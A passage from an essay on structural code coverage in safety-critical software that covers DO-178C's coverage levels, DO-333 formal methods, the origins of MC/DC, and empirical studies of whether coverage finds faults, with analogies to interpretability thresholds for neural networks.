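**Deactivated code.** If the company also sells a version with the older sensor, that version needs statements 2 and 3. The team keeps them, tests them in that version, and shows that they cannot run by accident in this one. Coverage of this version stays at 83%, and the team records why.

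The standards differ in how they treat dead code. According to Rapita Systems, the remedy under the aviation rules is to remove it. NASA's guidance accepts that a project may leave dead code in place untested, but advises the manager to ensure that it does not run accidentally. ISO 26262 allows a released product to contain unspecified functions, such as debugging code, as long as they do not interfere with the safety requirements. The company does not have to remove such code if it can ensure that the code stays deactivated. Removal counts as a change to the software and has to go through the change process, which is reasonable, since a late deletion can itself introduce an error.

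### Why 100% means "covered or justified"

DO-178C requires engineers to achieve each type of coverage, which the industry takes to mean 100%. But a project can meet the objective while its tool reports less, as the deactivated code shows. Every item on the list must either have run in a requirements-based test or have an explanation that the reviewers accept. NASA's guidance similarly lets projects make up a coverage shortfall with additional requirements-based tests, inspection or analysis.

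Some code can never reach 100% coverage. Chilenski found a few avionics expressions that no tests could cover, and defensive programming produces more such code. ISO 26262 highly recommends defensive techniques at ASIL C and D, such as checking that a divisor is not zero before dividing by it. If the rest of the program works properly and never supplies a zero, no ordinary test can reach the code that handles one. Following this recommendation therefore makes the standard's coverage recommendations harder to meet at the same levels.

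Testers can exercise defensive code through fault injection, in which they corrupt a variable or alter the program to see how it responds. ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for units at every ASIL and highly recommends it at D. Alternatively, testers can inspect the code by hand and record the result. Pothon reports that in aviation, defensive programming does not remove the need for requirements that specify the correct response to abnormal inputs. Such a requirement gives testers a basis for the expected result.

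A rule of "100% or a justification" makes engineers investigate every gap in coverage, whereas a lower threshold lets them ignore whatever falls outside it, including any unintended function there. Had the valve program needed only 80% statement coverage, it would have passed with 83%, and nobody would have had to look at statement 3. The team would have missed the broken cable problem. Similarly, a requirement to explain 90% of a neural network's computation would match the aviation rule only if developers also had to account for the other 10%.

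The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the quality of the justifications. Where unit coverage is insufficient, ISO 26262 requires either more tests or a rationale based on other methods. The rationale may be that the uncovered code is for debugging, that it belongs to another configuration, or that engineers inspected it by hand. It can also refer to the state of the art, which seems to let a company argue that its coverage is as good as the industry can achieve. ISO 26262 sets no limit on how much code a company may justify in these ways.

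NASA has more explicit checks. Its software assurance staff, who oversee the developers' work, analyse the untested code and assess the risk of leaving it untested. The project then presents the coverage data and the reasons for any gaps at its major reviews.

### Proof in place of testing

Engineers can sometimes prove that software is correct for all inputs, which is better than testing a sample of them. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, explains how to use such proofs as evidence for certification. A formal method is a mathematical analysis of a precise model of the software, which can be the code itself. Engineers write a requirement in logical notation, and a tool tries to prove that the software always satisfies it.

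The four MC/DC tests did not catch the missing brackets in the valve decision "A and (B or C)". A proof attempt would have caught them, because it covers every combination of the conditions. For a comparison such as "p > 100", it would also cover the boundary value, p = 100.

But proof creates a problem for the coverage objectives, because a proof does not run the program and so leaves no structural coverage to measure. For the parts of the software where proof replaces testing, DO-333 has other objectives in place of structural coverage:

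- The analysis covers each requirement completely, and the engineers justify every assumption that the proof relies on.
- The set of requirements is complete. It specifies an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- The software has no unintended data flow, meaning that its outputs depend only on the inputs that the requirements mention.
- The engineers have identified any code that does not trace to a requirement, including dead and deactivated code.

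These objectives correspond closely to the causes of unexercised code. Complete analysis of each requirement is meant to find missing tests, the completeness check is meant to find missing requirements, and the last objective covers dead and deactivated code. The data flow objective would also have exposed the problem in the valve program, because statement 3 makes the valve depend on an earlier reading, and no requirement included that dependence.

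DO-333 therefore shows that the aviation rules accept an alternative to structural coverage for looking for these problems. This matters for neural networks, where the program's structure reveals very little. A developer could in principle pursue the same aims without using coverage percentages, but would need a complete statement of what the network is supposed to do, because all four substitute objectives refer to requirements. Such a statement is much harder to write for a chatbot than for software that controls a valve.

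In *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a presentation on the draft, Joyce described the aim as making formal methods "at least as good as" the conventional approach, including in avoiding undocumented code. Proof also has gaps. Engineers often prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, so they must either show that the properties still hold after compilation or analyse the machine code itself. In the second case, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper by an industry user group, the objectives for the program stay the same, but another applies to the use of the formal method.

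Manufacturers have had some help in applying the supplement. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three techniques to a flight guidance system with two channels, in a project for NASA:

- Theorem proving, in which a computer checks a step-by-step logical argument.
- Model checking, in which a tool searches every state that a model of the system can reach.
- Abstract interpretation, in which a tool calculates limits on the values that a program can produce.

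The studies show what the evidence could look like but are not full certification efforts. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes the lack of general agreement on how to apply DO-333 as a major obstacle to using proof in avionics certification. It also describes a detailed process for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The process replaces certain kinds of testing and includes the substitute coverage objectives.

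## Why the coverage levels were set where they are

The coverage levels in DO-178C date from DO-178B, completed in 1992. Holloway notes in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that DO-178B contains little or no explanation of how each objective contributes to safety. The reasons on record come from later clarifications, a rationale published to accompany DO-178C, and engineers who worked with the rules. These sources explain fairly well why aviation requires structural coverage and why higher software levels require stricter measures, but they give much less reason for matching each measure to its particular level.

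### How the three measures entered the standard

RTCA issued the first DO-178 in 1982 and DO-178A in 1985. DO-178A required structural testing without defining it, so manufacturers could have complied in very different ways. Work on DO-178B started in 1989. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes it as a complete rewrite that increased the number of software levels and added tables of the objectives for each level. DO-178B also replaced the undefined structural testing with the three coverage objectives for levels C, B and A.

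MC/DC was new to the standard. According to the later rationale, which Holloway quotes, it came from the testing of hardware logic, where engineers concentrated on showing that each term in a Boolean expression could affect the result. Three aircraft programmes had applied this approach to software, and the committee drew on their experience. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, credit the criterion to Chilenski and Miller, who published their article on it in 1994, two years after DO-178B had made MC/DC an objective. At the time, Chilenski worked at Boeing and Miller at Collins Commercial Avionics, an equipment supplier owned by Rockwell.

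LDRA, which sells coverage tools, says its chief executive, Mike Hennell, was "instrumental" in getting structural coverage objectives into the standard. This is the company's own account of its influence, but it shows that at least one participant had a commercial interest in the outcome.

The levels have lasted partly because the committee that wrote DO-178C, which met from 2005 to 2011, had instructions to keep it compatible with DO-178B except where the old text failed to address current practice or new technology. The committee kept all three measures at the same levels.

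### Unintended functions

The official clarification that calls structural coverage "a technically feasible solution" is the answer to question 43 in a list of frequently asked questions about DO-178B. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce the answer, which gives structural coverage analysis three purposes:

- to provide evidence that engineers verified the code structure to the degree required for its software level
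- to support a claim that the software has no unintended functions
- to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were

A note to the answer adds that, as well as running a piece of code, the tester must compare its behaviour with the requirement that the code traces to.

The purpose concerning the "degree required" is a circular explanation of the levels, because the levels set that degree. The concern about unintended functions is a better explanation. Holloway connects it to severity, reasoning that an unintended function could make an aircraft less safe, so finding one matters more at higher levels.

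This also gives some reason for using finer measures at the highest levels. Statement coverage can reveal a line of code that implements no requirement, but an unintended function can also be part of a single expression. For example, the relief valve's requirement mentions only the master switch, but the programmer made the valve depend on the pressure sensors too. Tests can achieve full decision coverage without exposing that dependence, but full MC/DC requires exposing it.

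But the argument does not justify where the finer measures start. DO-178B requires no MC/DC at level B, yet an unintended function inside an expression could contribute to a hazardous failure at that level as easily as to a catastrophic one at level A.

### Coverage as a check on the process

Chilenski saw a different purpose for coverage, writing that its major use is for "process assurance and improvement, not for finding errors in the product." In his view, requirements-based testing depends on rules of thumb and personal opinion, so one team may consider tests adequate that another considers inadequate. Coverage provides an objective check because the tester does not choose what must be covered.

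He illustrated the need for this with a well-known exercise in which a program reads the lengths of three sides and reports whether they form an equilateral, isosceles, scalene or invalid triangle. The requirements suggest checking validity first and then working out the type. A tester who thinks of the problem this way might choose four inputs:

- 3, 3, 3 (equilateral)
- 3, 3, 4 (isosceles)
- 3, 4, 5 (scalene)
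- 1, 2, 5 (invalid, because the two short sides cannot meet)

These inputs suit a program that checks validity once, at the start. But another programmer might work out the type first and then check validity separately for each of the three types. In that program, the input 1, 2, 5 makes only the scalene check fail, and the inputs don't include an invalid isosceles triangle such as 1, 1, 5. Decision coverage would reveal the gap because the isosceles check never came out "invalid".

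Chilenski would have the team do more than add the missing test, 1, 1, 5. If the tests missed an error case, the team's method for choosing tests probably neglects error cases in general, so the team should improve the method and apply it again. When he found uncovered code, it was most often because a programmer had made a design decision without writing it down. That decision should have become a low-level requirement, which should have led to a test.

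On this account, each measure checks whether the testers considered one kind of choice that the developers made:

- A statement represents something that the developers thought the system had to do.
- A decision represents a situation that they thought needed special handling.
- A condition marks a boundary between such situations.

This explains why the measures come in the order they do and why the target is 100%, with a justification for anything left uncovered. If a gap is a symptom of a flaw in the process, engineers should investigate it even when it makes up only 1% of the code. A lower target would make sense if coverage were mainly meant to limit the number of remaining errors, but Chilenski did not think it was.

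He wrote this nine years after DO-178B, in a report for the FAA responding to complaints that MC/DC does not find errors. He was defending the requirement and had helped create the measure, so his account is weaker evidence of what the committee had in mind in 1992.

### The cost of going further

The best-documented reason for the choice at level A is that more exhaustive testing was impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues repeat a "legend" that some people once wanted level A software tested with every combination of conditions in every decision. The rationale Holloway quotes supports the substance of this legend. According to it, the committee wanted engineers to explore all logic expressions fully, recognised that this was impractical, and adopted MC/DC as a compromise.

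Hayhurst and colleagues use a decision with 36 conditions to show how impractical it was to test every combination. At 100 tests a second, running them all would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

Of the expressions that Chilenski extracted from level A software, 98.5% had five conditions or fewer. If each of these expressions had its own tests, testing every combination would take about 58,000 tests. MC/DC would take about 45,000, at n + 1 tests for an expression with n conditions. The committee could therefore have required every combination for these short expressions and MC/DC for longer ones, which would have needed roughly 28% more tests on the short ones. The calculation is rough because one test can exercise many expressions and some combinations are impossible. The software also dates from 1995, after DO-178B came into force, and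 programmers may have kept their logic simple to make MC/DC easier. Still, the calculation suggests that MC/DC for every expression was one of several feasible rules.

After MC/DC became an objective, much of the industry complained about it. The FAA started a programme to reduce the cost and delay of software approval without compromising safety, and its technical team surveyed people who worked under the rules. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports that 300 people replied, including software developers, aircraft manufacturers and engineers designated as FAA representatives. More than 75% said the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

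These survey figures measure opinion, largely among people whose companies paid for the testing. Hayhurst and Veerhusen thought some of the difficulty came from a shortage of information about how to apply MC/DC. They also cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, who found MC/DC relatively expensive but not significantly more expensive than lower levels of coverage. The survey and the case study are compatible if most of the expense lies in building a thorough test process and the final step to MC/DC adds little. One case study and an opinion survey are not enough to establish whether that is true.

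### From severity to stringency

Holloway finds it intuitive that engineers should be more confident they have not missed an error when tests run more of a program's structure, and that they need more confidence where an error could do more harm. But this principle does not determine which coverage measure each level should require.

The rationale published with DO-178C says only that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory" for level C and that decision coverage was "considered sufficient" for the more serious class of failure at level B. It gives no evidence or argument for either decision. It explains how the committee reached its choice only for MC/DC.

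The failure probability that the FAA tolerates falls by a factor of 100 with each level. Deriving the levels from risk would therefore have required evidence that each set of objectives makes dangerous software failures about 100 times rarer than the set below it.

Chilenski's error model comes closest to putting a number on each coverage measure, and it does not support such a claim. For a decision with three conditions, moving from statement to decision coverage cuts the share of wrong functions that the minimum tests miss by a factor of only two, and moving from decision coverage to MC/DC cuts it by a further factor of about four. Four-fifths of expressions have a single condition, and for these MC/DC gains nothing over decision coverage. Chilenski also did this work too late to have influenced the levels.

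Other requirements besides coverage also change between levels, however. Level A software needs more checks by independent engineers, for example, and all the objectives together might have a much larger effect than coverage alone. Nobody has quantified that combined effect either. Holloway and Graydon considered attaching numbers to the objectives but rejected the idea because they would have had to guess how effective each one is.

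Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They wrote it as an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a conclusion about a system. Each step needs a warrant, their term for the reason the evidence is enough to support the conclusion, and they could seldom find one. At level D, for example, engineers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to their source. The only warrant Holloway and Graydon could write was that showing these things is sufficient for level D.

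Holloway and Graydon chose not to invent better reasons, because they expected every reader to dispute any they offered. In their experience, members of the DO-178C committee generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the specific reasons and even less on why particular objectives belonged to particular levels. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this has practical consequences, since companies report that different assessors demand different things. If nobody has written down why a piece of evidence is enough, two assessors can reasonably disagree about whether it is.

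### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Hayhurst and colleagues write that people rely on structural coverage partly because there is no direct measure of software's failure rate. A regulator might prefer such a measure to coverage, but for the higher levels, simple arithmetic shows how hard the failure rate would be to measure.

If a program fails at an average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run that a program failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ.

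| Software level | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one computer | Time on 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The FAA's probabilities apply to failures of aircraft functions, not to software alone, so the table is only an illustration. It is also optimistic. The test inputs would have to resemble those of real flights in the right proportions, including rare emergencies, and a thousand computers would help only if each received different inputs. If engineers corrected a failure, they would have a new program and would have to start counting again. Airlines could eventually supply the hours, but only by flying passengers on software not yet shown to be safe.

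A smaller test campaign proves very little about level A software. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the tester could claim only that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 hours, which is 300,000 times the tolerated rate.

Coverage cannot supply the missing evidence, because a failure rate depends on how often the aircraft encounters the inputs that trigger an error. The version of the valve program with the missing brackets opens the valve when the master switch is off and the second sensor reads high. The failure rate is 10⁻¹ per hour if this happens once in 10 hours of operation, and 10⁻⁷ per hour if it happens once in 10 million hours. The code, the tests and the MC/DC report are identical in both cases. Engineers could convert a coverage figure to a failure rate only if they knew which errors remain and how often their triggers occur, and if they knew that, they would correct the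 errors.

### What the safety record can support

The strongest argument for aviation's rules is that they seem to work. Holloway wrote that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error in roughly two decades of DO-178B. He added, citing the computer scientist John Rushby, that warning systems that depend heavily on software had nearly eliminated crashes in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground, once among the most common kinds of accident.

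He was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The software did what its designers intended, so the crashes do not show that the coverage rules failed to catch coding errors. They illustrate an assumption Holloway had identified in DO-178C, which is meant to ensure that software meets its requirements. Meeting them makes an aircraft safe only if a separate safety process has already supplied all the right requirements. Holloway and Graydon add that the standard also depends on that process to assign the correct level. If analysts grade dangerous software as level D, engineers can follow every rule without measuring its structural coverage.

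The safety record also doesn't show how much coverage contributes. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway concede that aviation software has a good safety record but write that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" means. Airliner manufacturers follow the software rules as part of a larger system that includes redundant equipment, flight testing, trained crews and a ban on designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. There is no comparable fleet whose makers skipped MC/DC. One would expect a good record whether coverage is essential or the other safeguards prevent most accidents.

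### In what sense the levels are principled

The coverage levels are not derived from a risk target. The rationale gives no failure rate for any coverage measure, nobody has since demonstrated a link between coverage and failure rate, and testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. DO-178C contains no method that interpretability researchers could use to convert percentage covered into probability of disaster.

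DO-178B requires statement coverage at level C, decision coverage at level B and MC/DC at level A. Tests that achieve MC/DC also achieve decision coverage, and tests that achieve decision coverage normally run every statement, so the evidence required at a higher level is never weaker than at a lower one. Hayhurst and colleagues list two other measures that fit into the same sequence. Condition/decision coverage requires every condition and every decision to come out both true and false, and multiple condition coverage requires every combination of condition outcomes. Three measures of increasing strength can be chosen from these five in ten ways. The ordering does not establish that DO-178B's choice is better than the other nine, or that structural coverage should begin at level C rather than level D.

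The coverage levels rest on agreement among experts, who had the experience of three aircraft programmes with the approach behind MC/DC and knew that testing every combination of conditions was impractical. This is a respectable basis for an engineering rule, but it is specific to the kind of software those experts knew. A committee setting thresholds for interpretability could likewise try a measure on several real models before requiring it, but the figures in DO-178C would not help it choose the threshold.

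## Whether reaching coverage finds faults

The committee behind DO-178B chose its coverage levels without evidence that reaching them removes errors. Researchers have since collected some evidence, and their results depend on how testers use coverage. Testers can treat it as a target and write or generate tests until it reaches 100%. They can also treat it as an audit, in which they derive tests from the requirements, measure which code those tests missed and find out why. DO-178C requires an audit, since only requirements-based tests count towards its objectives. However, several of the best-known experiments study coverage as a target. A computer can generate thousands of tests from a program's structure, whereas engineers would need months to write as many from requirements.

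Most of these experiments use seeded faults, which are errors that researchers deliberately put into copies of a program. A set of tests, or suite, detects a seeded fault if at least one of its tests fails on the faulty copy. The usual measure of a suite's effectiveness is the share of seeded faults it detects.

### An audit of satellite software

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, used coverage to audit the attitude-control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. About 6,000 lines of C keep the satellite pointing in the right direction, and a failure could cause its loss. The software has ten modes, from tumbling after release to steady observation, and much of its logic decides when to switch between them.

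Dupuy and Leveson first wrote functional tests from the specification and ran them against a simulator of the satellite and its surroundings. These tests found several errors, including a threshold that was a thousand times too large. Dupuy and Leveson then measured coverage with three tools. Most of the code the tests had missed handled errors that the simulations had never produced, such as an invalid mode, a failed magnetometer or an implausible voltage reading.

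The extra tests, and the investigation of why the code had not run, exposed problems that the functional tests had missed:

- The program originally recorded the state of the solar paddles as 0 (stowed) or 1 (deployed). The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, which made the value 15 when all were deployed, but several places in the code still compared it with 1. With the paddles out, the controller therefore used the inertia figures for stowed paddles. The two sets of figures were so similar that the satellite's simulated behaviour looked normal.
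- When a test selected an invalid magnetometer, the program followed a memory address that the code had never set, and crashed.
- If one sun sensor reported an error, the program discarded the data from all of them. This made sense for a brief interruption, but a permanent fault in one sensor would have left the satellite without any sun data.

Other gaps had the causes that gap resolution is designed to find. The testers had forgotten the case in which the satellite enters mode 6 with its paddles already deployed. The specification omitted the checks on sensor errors and voltage, so the testers could not have derived functional tests for them from it. One function that limited the torque commands was dead code, because another function already limited them.

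Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to reach than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition.

Dupuy and Leveson concluded that a weaker measure than MC/DC would "clearly" not have ensured the same safety, but their results support this less firmly. One problem was found only because of MC/DC, and it was harmless. The paddle error was important, but they acknowledge that decision coverage would also have revealed it. They attribute this to luck, because the paddle decision happened to contain an "or", while the decision with the harmless problem contained an "and". They are right that another program could have turned out differently, but in this one nearly all the benefit came from auditing the structure at all rather than from the step up to MC/DC.

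The study also had no comparison group. A second team might have found the same errors by spending the same 40% of the time on more functional tests, perhaps with an instruction to concentrate on error handling. Dupuy and Leveson call their study a single data point, but note that companies have good reason not to publish their own testing data. The study is still direct evidence that a coverage audit can find serious errors in real aerospace software.

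### Tests generated to reach coverage

Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied what happens when coverage becomes the target. They generated tests with a model checker, which searches every reachable state. For each coverage item, they had the tool try to prove that no input could exercise it. If the claim was false, the tool produced a sequence of inputs that exercised the item, and the researchers used that sequence as a test.

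This method produces one test per item, so many of the tests overlap. Heimdahl and George, in *Test-Suite Reduction for Model Based Tests*, examined the effect of removing the overlap. They used a model of a flight guidance system from Rockwell Collins, an avionics supplier, and seeded 100 faults of the kinds its developers had made. They then reduced the test suites without losing any coverage, and the smaller suites detected noticeably fewer faults. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. One group had found that such cuts caused almost no loss of fault detection, while two others had found a large loss.

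Gay, Staats and colleagues (*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*) compared tests generated to reach coverage with random tests. They used seven programs: two parts each of a cockpit display system, a flight guidance system and an infusion pump, and a model of a space shuttle docking with a space station. For each program they seeded 250 faults and discarded any they could show had no effect. They also generated 1,000 random tests.

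Their experiment approximates both uses of coverage. For coverage as a target, they generated tests specifically for MC/DC. For the other use, they kept a test from the random pool only if it covered something new. They compared each kind of suite with purely random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median share of seeded faults detected when the tests checked only the program's outputs.

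| Program | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Picked from random tests using MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
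| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

On the four avionics programs, tests generated for MC/DC did worse than random tests. The generated tests did far better than random tests on the other three programs, because those programs have behaviour that starts only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests seldom produce. Even there, the generated tests missed more than half of the faults.

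Selecting random tests by their coverage gave a small improvement on three of the avionics programs. On the first display program, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Selecting by coverage made almost no difference on the other three programs, where all 1,000 random tests together reached only 49% to 64% MC/DC. Gay and colleagues "weakly" conclude that coverage helps as a supplement to another way of creating tests.

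The generated tests did badly on the avionics programs because the model checker tends to find the shortest way to exercise each item. It changes a few inputs, leaves the others at their default values and stops once it has exercised the item, often before an error can reach an output. On the first display program, the generated tests detected 18.6% of the faults when they checked only outputs and 88.6% when they also checked every internal variable, so they had triggered most of the faults without the errors showing in the outputs. Checking every variable is rarely practical, because someone has to work out the correct value of each one.

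The infusion pump programs also had known real faults, seven in one and three in the other. In the pump manager, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of random tests. These percentages are not shares of faults found, since one easily triggered fault can make many tests fail. Gay and colleagues attribute part of the difference between seeded and real faults to the kind of mistake involved. The seeded faults were slips in existing code, such as a wrong operator, while many of the real faults were omissions, such as the pump's inability to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Measuring coverage cannot reveal that code is missing if no test exercises the missing behaviour.

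### Rewriting the code to make MC/DC easier

Under CAST's literal reading of "decision", programmers cannot weaken MC/DC by moving logic out of "if" statements. But they can still make the criterion easier to satisfy by splitting a long expression into several short ones.

The relief valve decision can be written in two steps, as in CAST's example: X := B or C, then Y := A and X, where A is the master switch and B and C are the pressure sensors. The original four MC/DC tests cover this version, but so do four weaker ones: FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT. FTF and FFT show that each sensor can make X true. The master switch is off in both, so the valve stays shut whatever X is, but they still count because MC/DC for the first step depends only on X.

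Now suppose the requirement was that both sensors must read high, and the programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

| Test | X as coded | Valve as coded | Valve as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTF | True | Shut | Shut |
| FFT | True | Shut | Shut |
| TFF | False | Shut | Shut |
| TTT | True | Open | Open |

The program passes all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC. If the programmer had kept the logic in one expression, MC/DC would have required the test TTF, in which the valve opens when it should stay shut.

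Gay, Rajan and colleagues measured the effect on four real avionics systems in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016). They wrote two versions of each system with identical behaviour, one using only simple decisions with at most one logical operator each, and the other combining these into longer expressions. They then generated MC/DC tests for both versions.

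Full MC/DC generally took between 2 and 17 times as many tests on the version with longer expressions as on the simple version. Tests generated for the simple version achieved only 13% to 68% MC/DC on the version with longer expressions. They also detected 18% to 99% fewer of the faults seeded in that version than tests generated for it did. In the most extreme comparison, the tests for the longer expressions detected about 46 times as many faults, so the tests for the simple version must have detected about 2% of the faults at most.

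These tests were generated, so the effect sizes apply to coverage used as a target. But the same problem arises when coverage is used to audit tests. If a tester's requirements-based tests include FTF, FFT, TFF and TTT, an audit of the two-step valve program finds no gap, while an audit of the one-line program finds that the tests haven't shown the effect of either sensor. How thorough the audit is therefore depends on the programmer's style.

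Developers have good reasons to write short expressions, such as clarity, and doing so also saves money on testing. Gay and colleagues recommend that developers write code however they like but measure MC/DC on a version with the expressions combined, which a tool can produce automatically. They also criticise the coverage tools in Simulink, a popular system for designing control software as block diagrams, for treating each logic block as a separate decision, which is the most lenient way to measure MC/DC.

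The developers of the satellite software mostly used chains of nested "if" statements instead of compound decisions. Dupuy and Leveson thought this simple style made MC/DC easier to reach but the code harder to read and more prone to errors, and they had found one such error in the logic for leaving mode 3.

### Observable MC/DC

The weak valve tests and the model checker's tests share a flaw. In both, a condition can affect its decision without affecting anything the tester checks. To address this, the Minnesota group proposed a stricter measure called observable MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition affects its decision and that this effect reaches a value the test checks, such as an output.

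In the two-step valve program, this would rule out FTF as evidence for sensor B, because the switch is off and the valve stays shut regardless of sensor B. The tester would need TTF, which would expose the mistaken "or".

Tests generated for observable MC/DC did much better in the seven-program experiment. On the four avionics programs, they detected 90.5% to 97.5% of the seeded faults when they checked only outputs, compared with 77.4% to 90.1% for random tests of the same length. On the other three, they detected 26.9%, 43.3% and 58.3%, which was also well above the rates for random tests but still missed many of the faults.

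The measure is harder to satisfy than ordinary MC/DC. The model checker reached only 51% coverage on the docking program, although some of the remaining items may be impossible to cover. The tests also did worse than random ones at finding the alarm program's three real faults. Gay and colleagues suggest that this was mainly because one fault appeared only when an alarm condition was present at start-up, which random inputs produced almost every time. They recommend more work on cost before anyone replaces MC/DC with the new measure.

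### The defenders' reply

Defenders of MC/DC can answer that the Minnesota experiments test something the aviation standard does not require. If MC/DC is a measure of requirements-based tests, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe it, it is unsurprising that tests generated by a machine to satisfy it are poor.

An example from Hayhurst and Veerhusen shows how the audit is meant to work. The output must be true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A tester chooses the tests TT, TF and FT, which would be enough for MC/DC if the code used a single operator for "exactly one". But the programmer has written (A or B) and not (A and B). The audit shows that no test has run the "or" with both inputs false, so the tester adds FF. If the output were a warning that exactly one of two channels had failed, FF would be the normal case, in which neither had failed.

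Gay and colleagues largely accept the defenders' position. They write that their results reinforce the advice to apply coverage after creating the tests, to find code that the tests missed. But they worry that people won't follow this advice. Once a standard requires a measure, some testers will use a tool to generate tests that satisfy it, because this takes less work. An engineer could generate a test from the code, find a requirement that roughly fits it and record the link afterwards. The coverage report would show an assessor 100% whether the tests came from the code or from the requirements.

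There is also less evidence for the audit than this reply suggests. The seven-program experiment used random tests, which are a poor substitute for tests that engineers derive from requirements, so the main direct evidence for audits is the satellite study, which covers one program.

### Coverage or simply more tests

Test suites with higher coverage usually contain more tests, so when they detect more faults, it is hard to tell whether coverage or the number of tests is responsible. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the two effects by making 31,000 suites from randomly selected existing tests of five large Java programs. For each suite, they measured three kinds of coverage and the share of seeded faults detected.

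When they ignored suite size, coverage correlated moderately to highly with fault detection. When they compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was typically low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simpler ones. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target. Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that reviews software research for programmers, concluded more bluntly that the number of tests is the main predictor of fault detection.

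Rahul Gopinath had already objected to such readings. In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), he pointed out that the study's main result was a strong relationship between coverage and fault detection, which weakened only after controlling for suite size. He and his colleagues had presented a different result at the same conference. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they argued that developers seldom choose between several suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one they have is any good. They therefore compared suites across many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted the detection of seeded faults better than block, branch or path coverage did.

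The dispute is partly about whether to hold suite size fixed at all. Suppose a rule requires 100% coverage, and a team responds by adding 50 tests that find three errors. Comparing suites of equal size would give coverage no credit for those errors, although the team wrote the tests because of the rule. But any 50 extra tests might have found them. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that size is neither a confounding factor nor something experimenters should manipulate directly, and propose a way to compare measures that accounts for size without forcing suites to be equal. Holmes, who co-wrote the 2014 study, and a critic of that study both worked on the 2020 paper, so the two had come to agree on method.

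Earlier studies had already reached different conclusions. According to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), one group found that fault detection was more closely related to coverage than to test suite size, and another found that both mattered.

Studies of real bugs are no more consistent. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises several. One examined the bug history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and bug detection in one system and a strong correlation in the other. But across whole projects, coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs that appeared after release, even after accounting for code size or complexity. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.17 between statement coverage and defects over 680 data points. This is statistically significant,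 but coverage accounts for only about 3% of the variation in defects. That may understate the effect of coverage, because developers often write more tests for code they expect to cause trouble.

Chekam and colleagues found that the rate of fault detection increases significantly only once coverage is already high, a result also summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*. If that holds generally, raising coverage from 40% to 60% would reveal few additional faults, and a lenient threshold could require most of the effort of a strict one with little of the benefit. This gives some support to aviation's demand for 100% coverage or a justification for any shortfall, but it does not show that fault detection follows the same curve for MC/DC in flight software.

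*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak to moderate correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs across all the suites. Every coefficient was below 0.5, and the lowest was 0.19, for a measure related to MC/DC. Coverage was better at ranking the language models that wrote the tests. When the researchers averaged each model's results, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to find more bugs. These stronger correlations rest on a small sample, with only one data point per model.

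### Level A and level B code on a military aircraft

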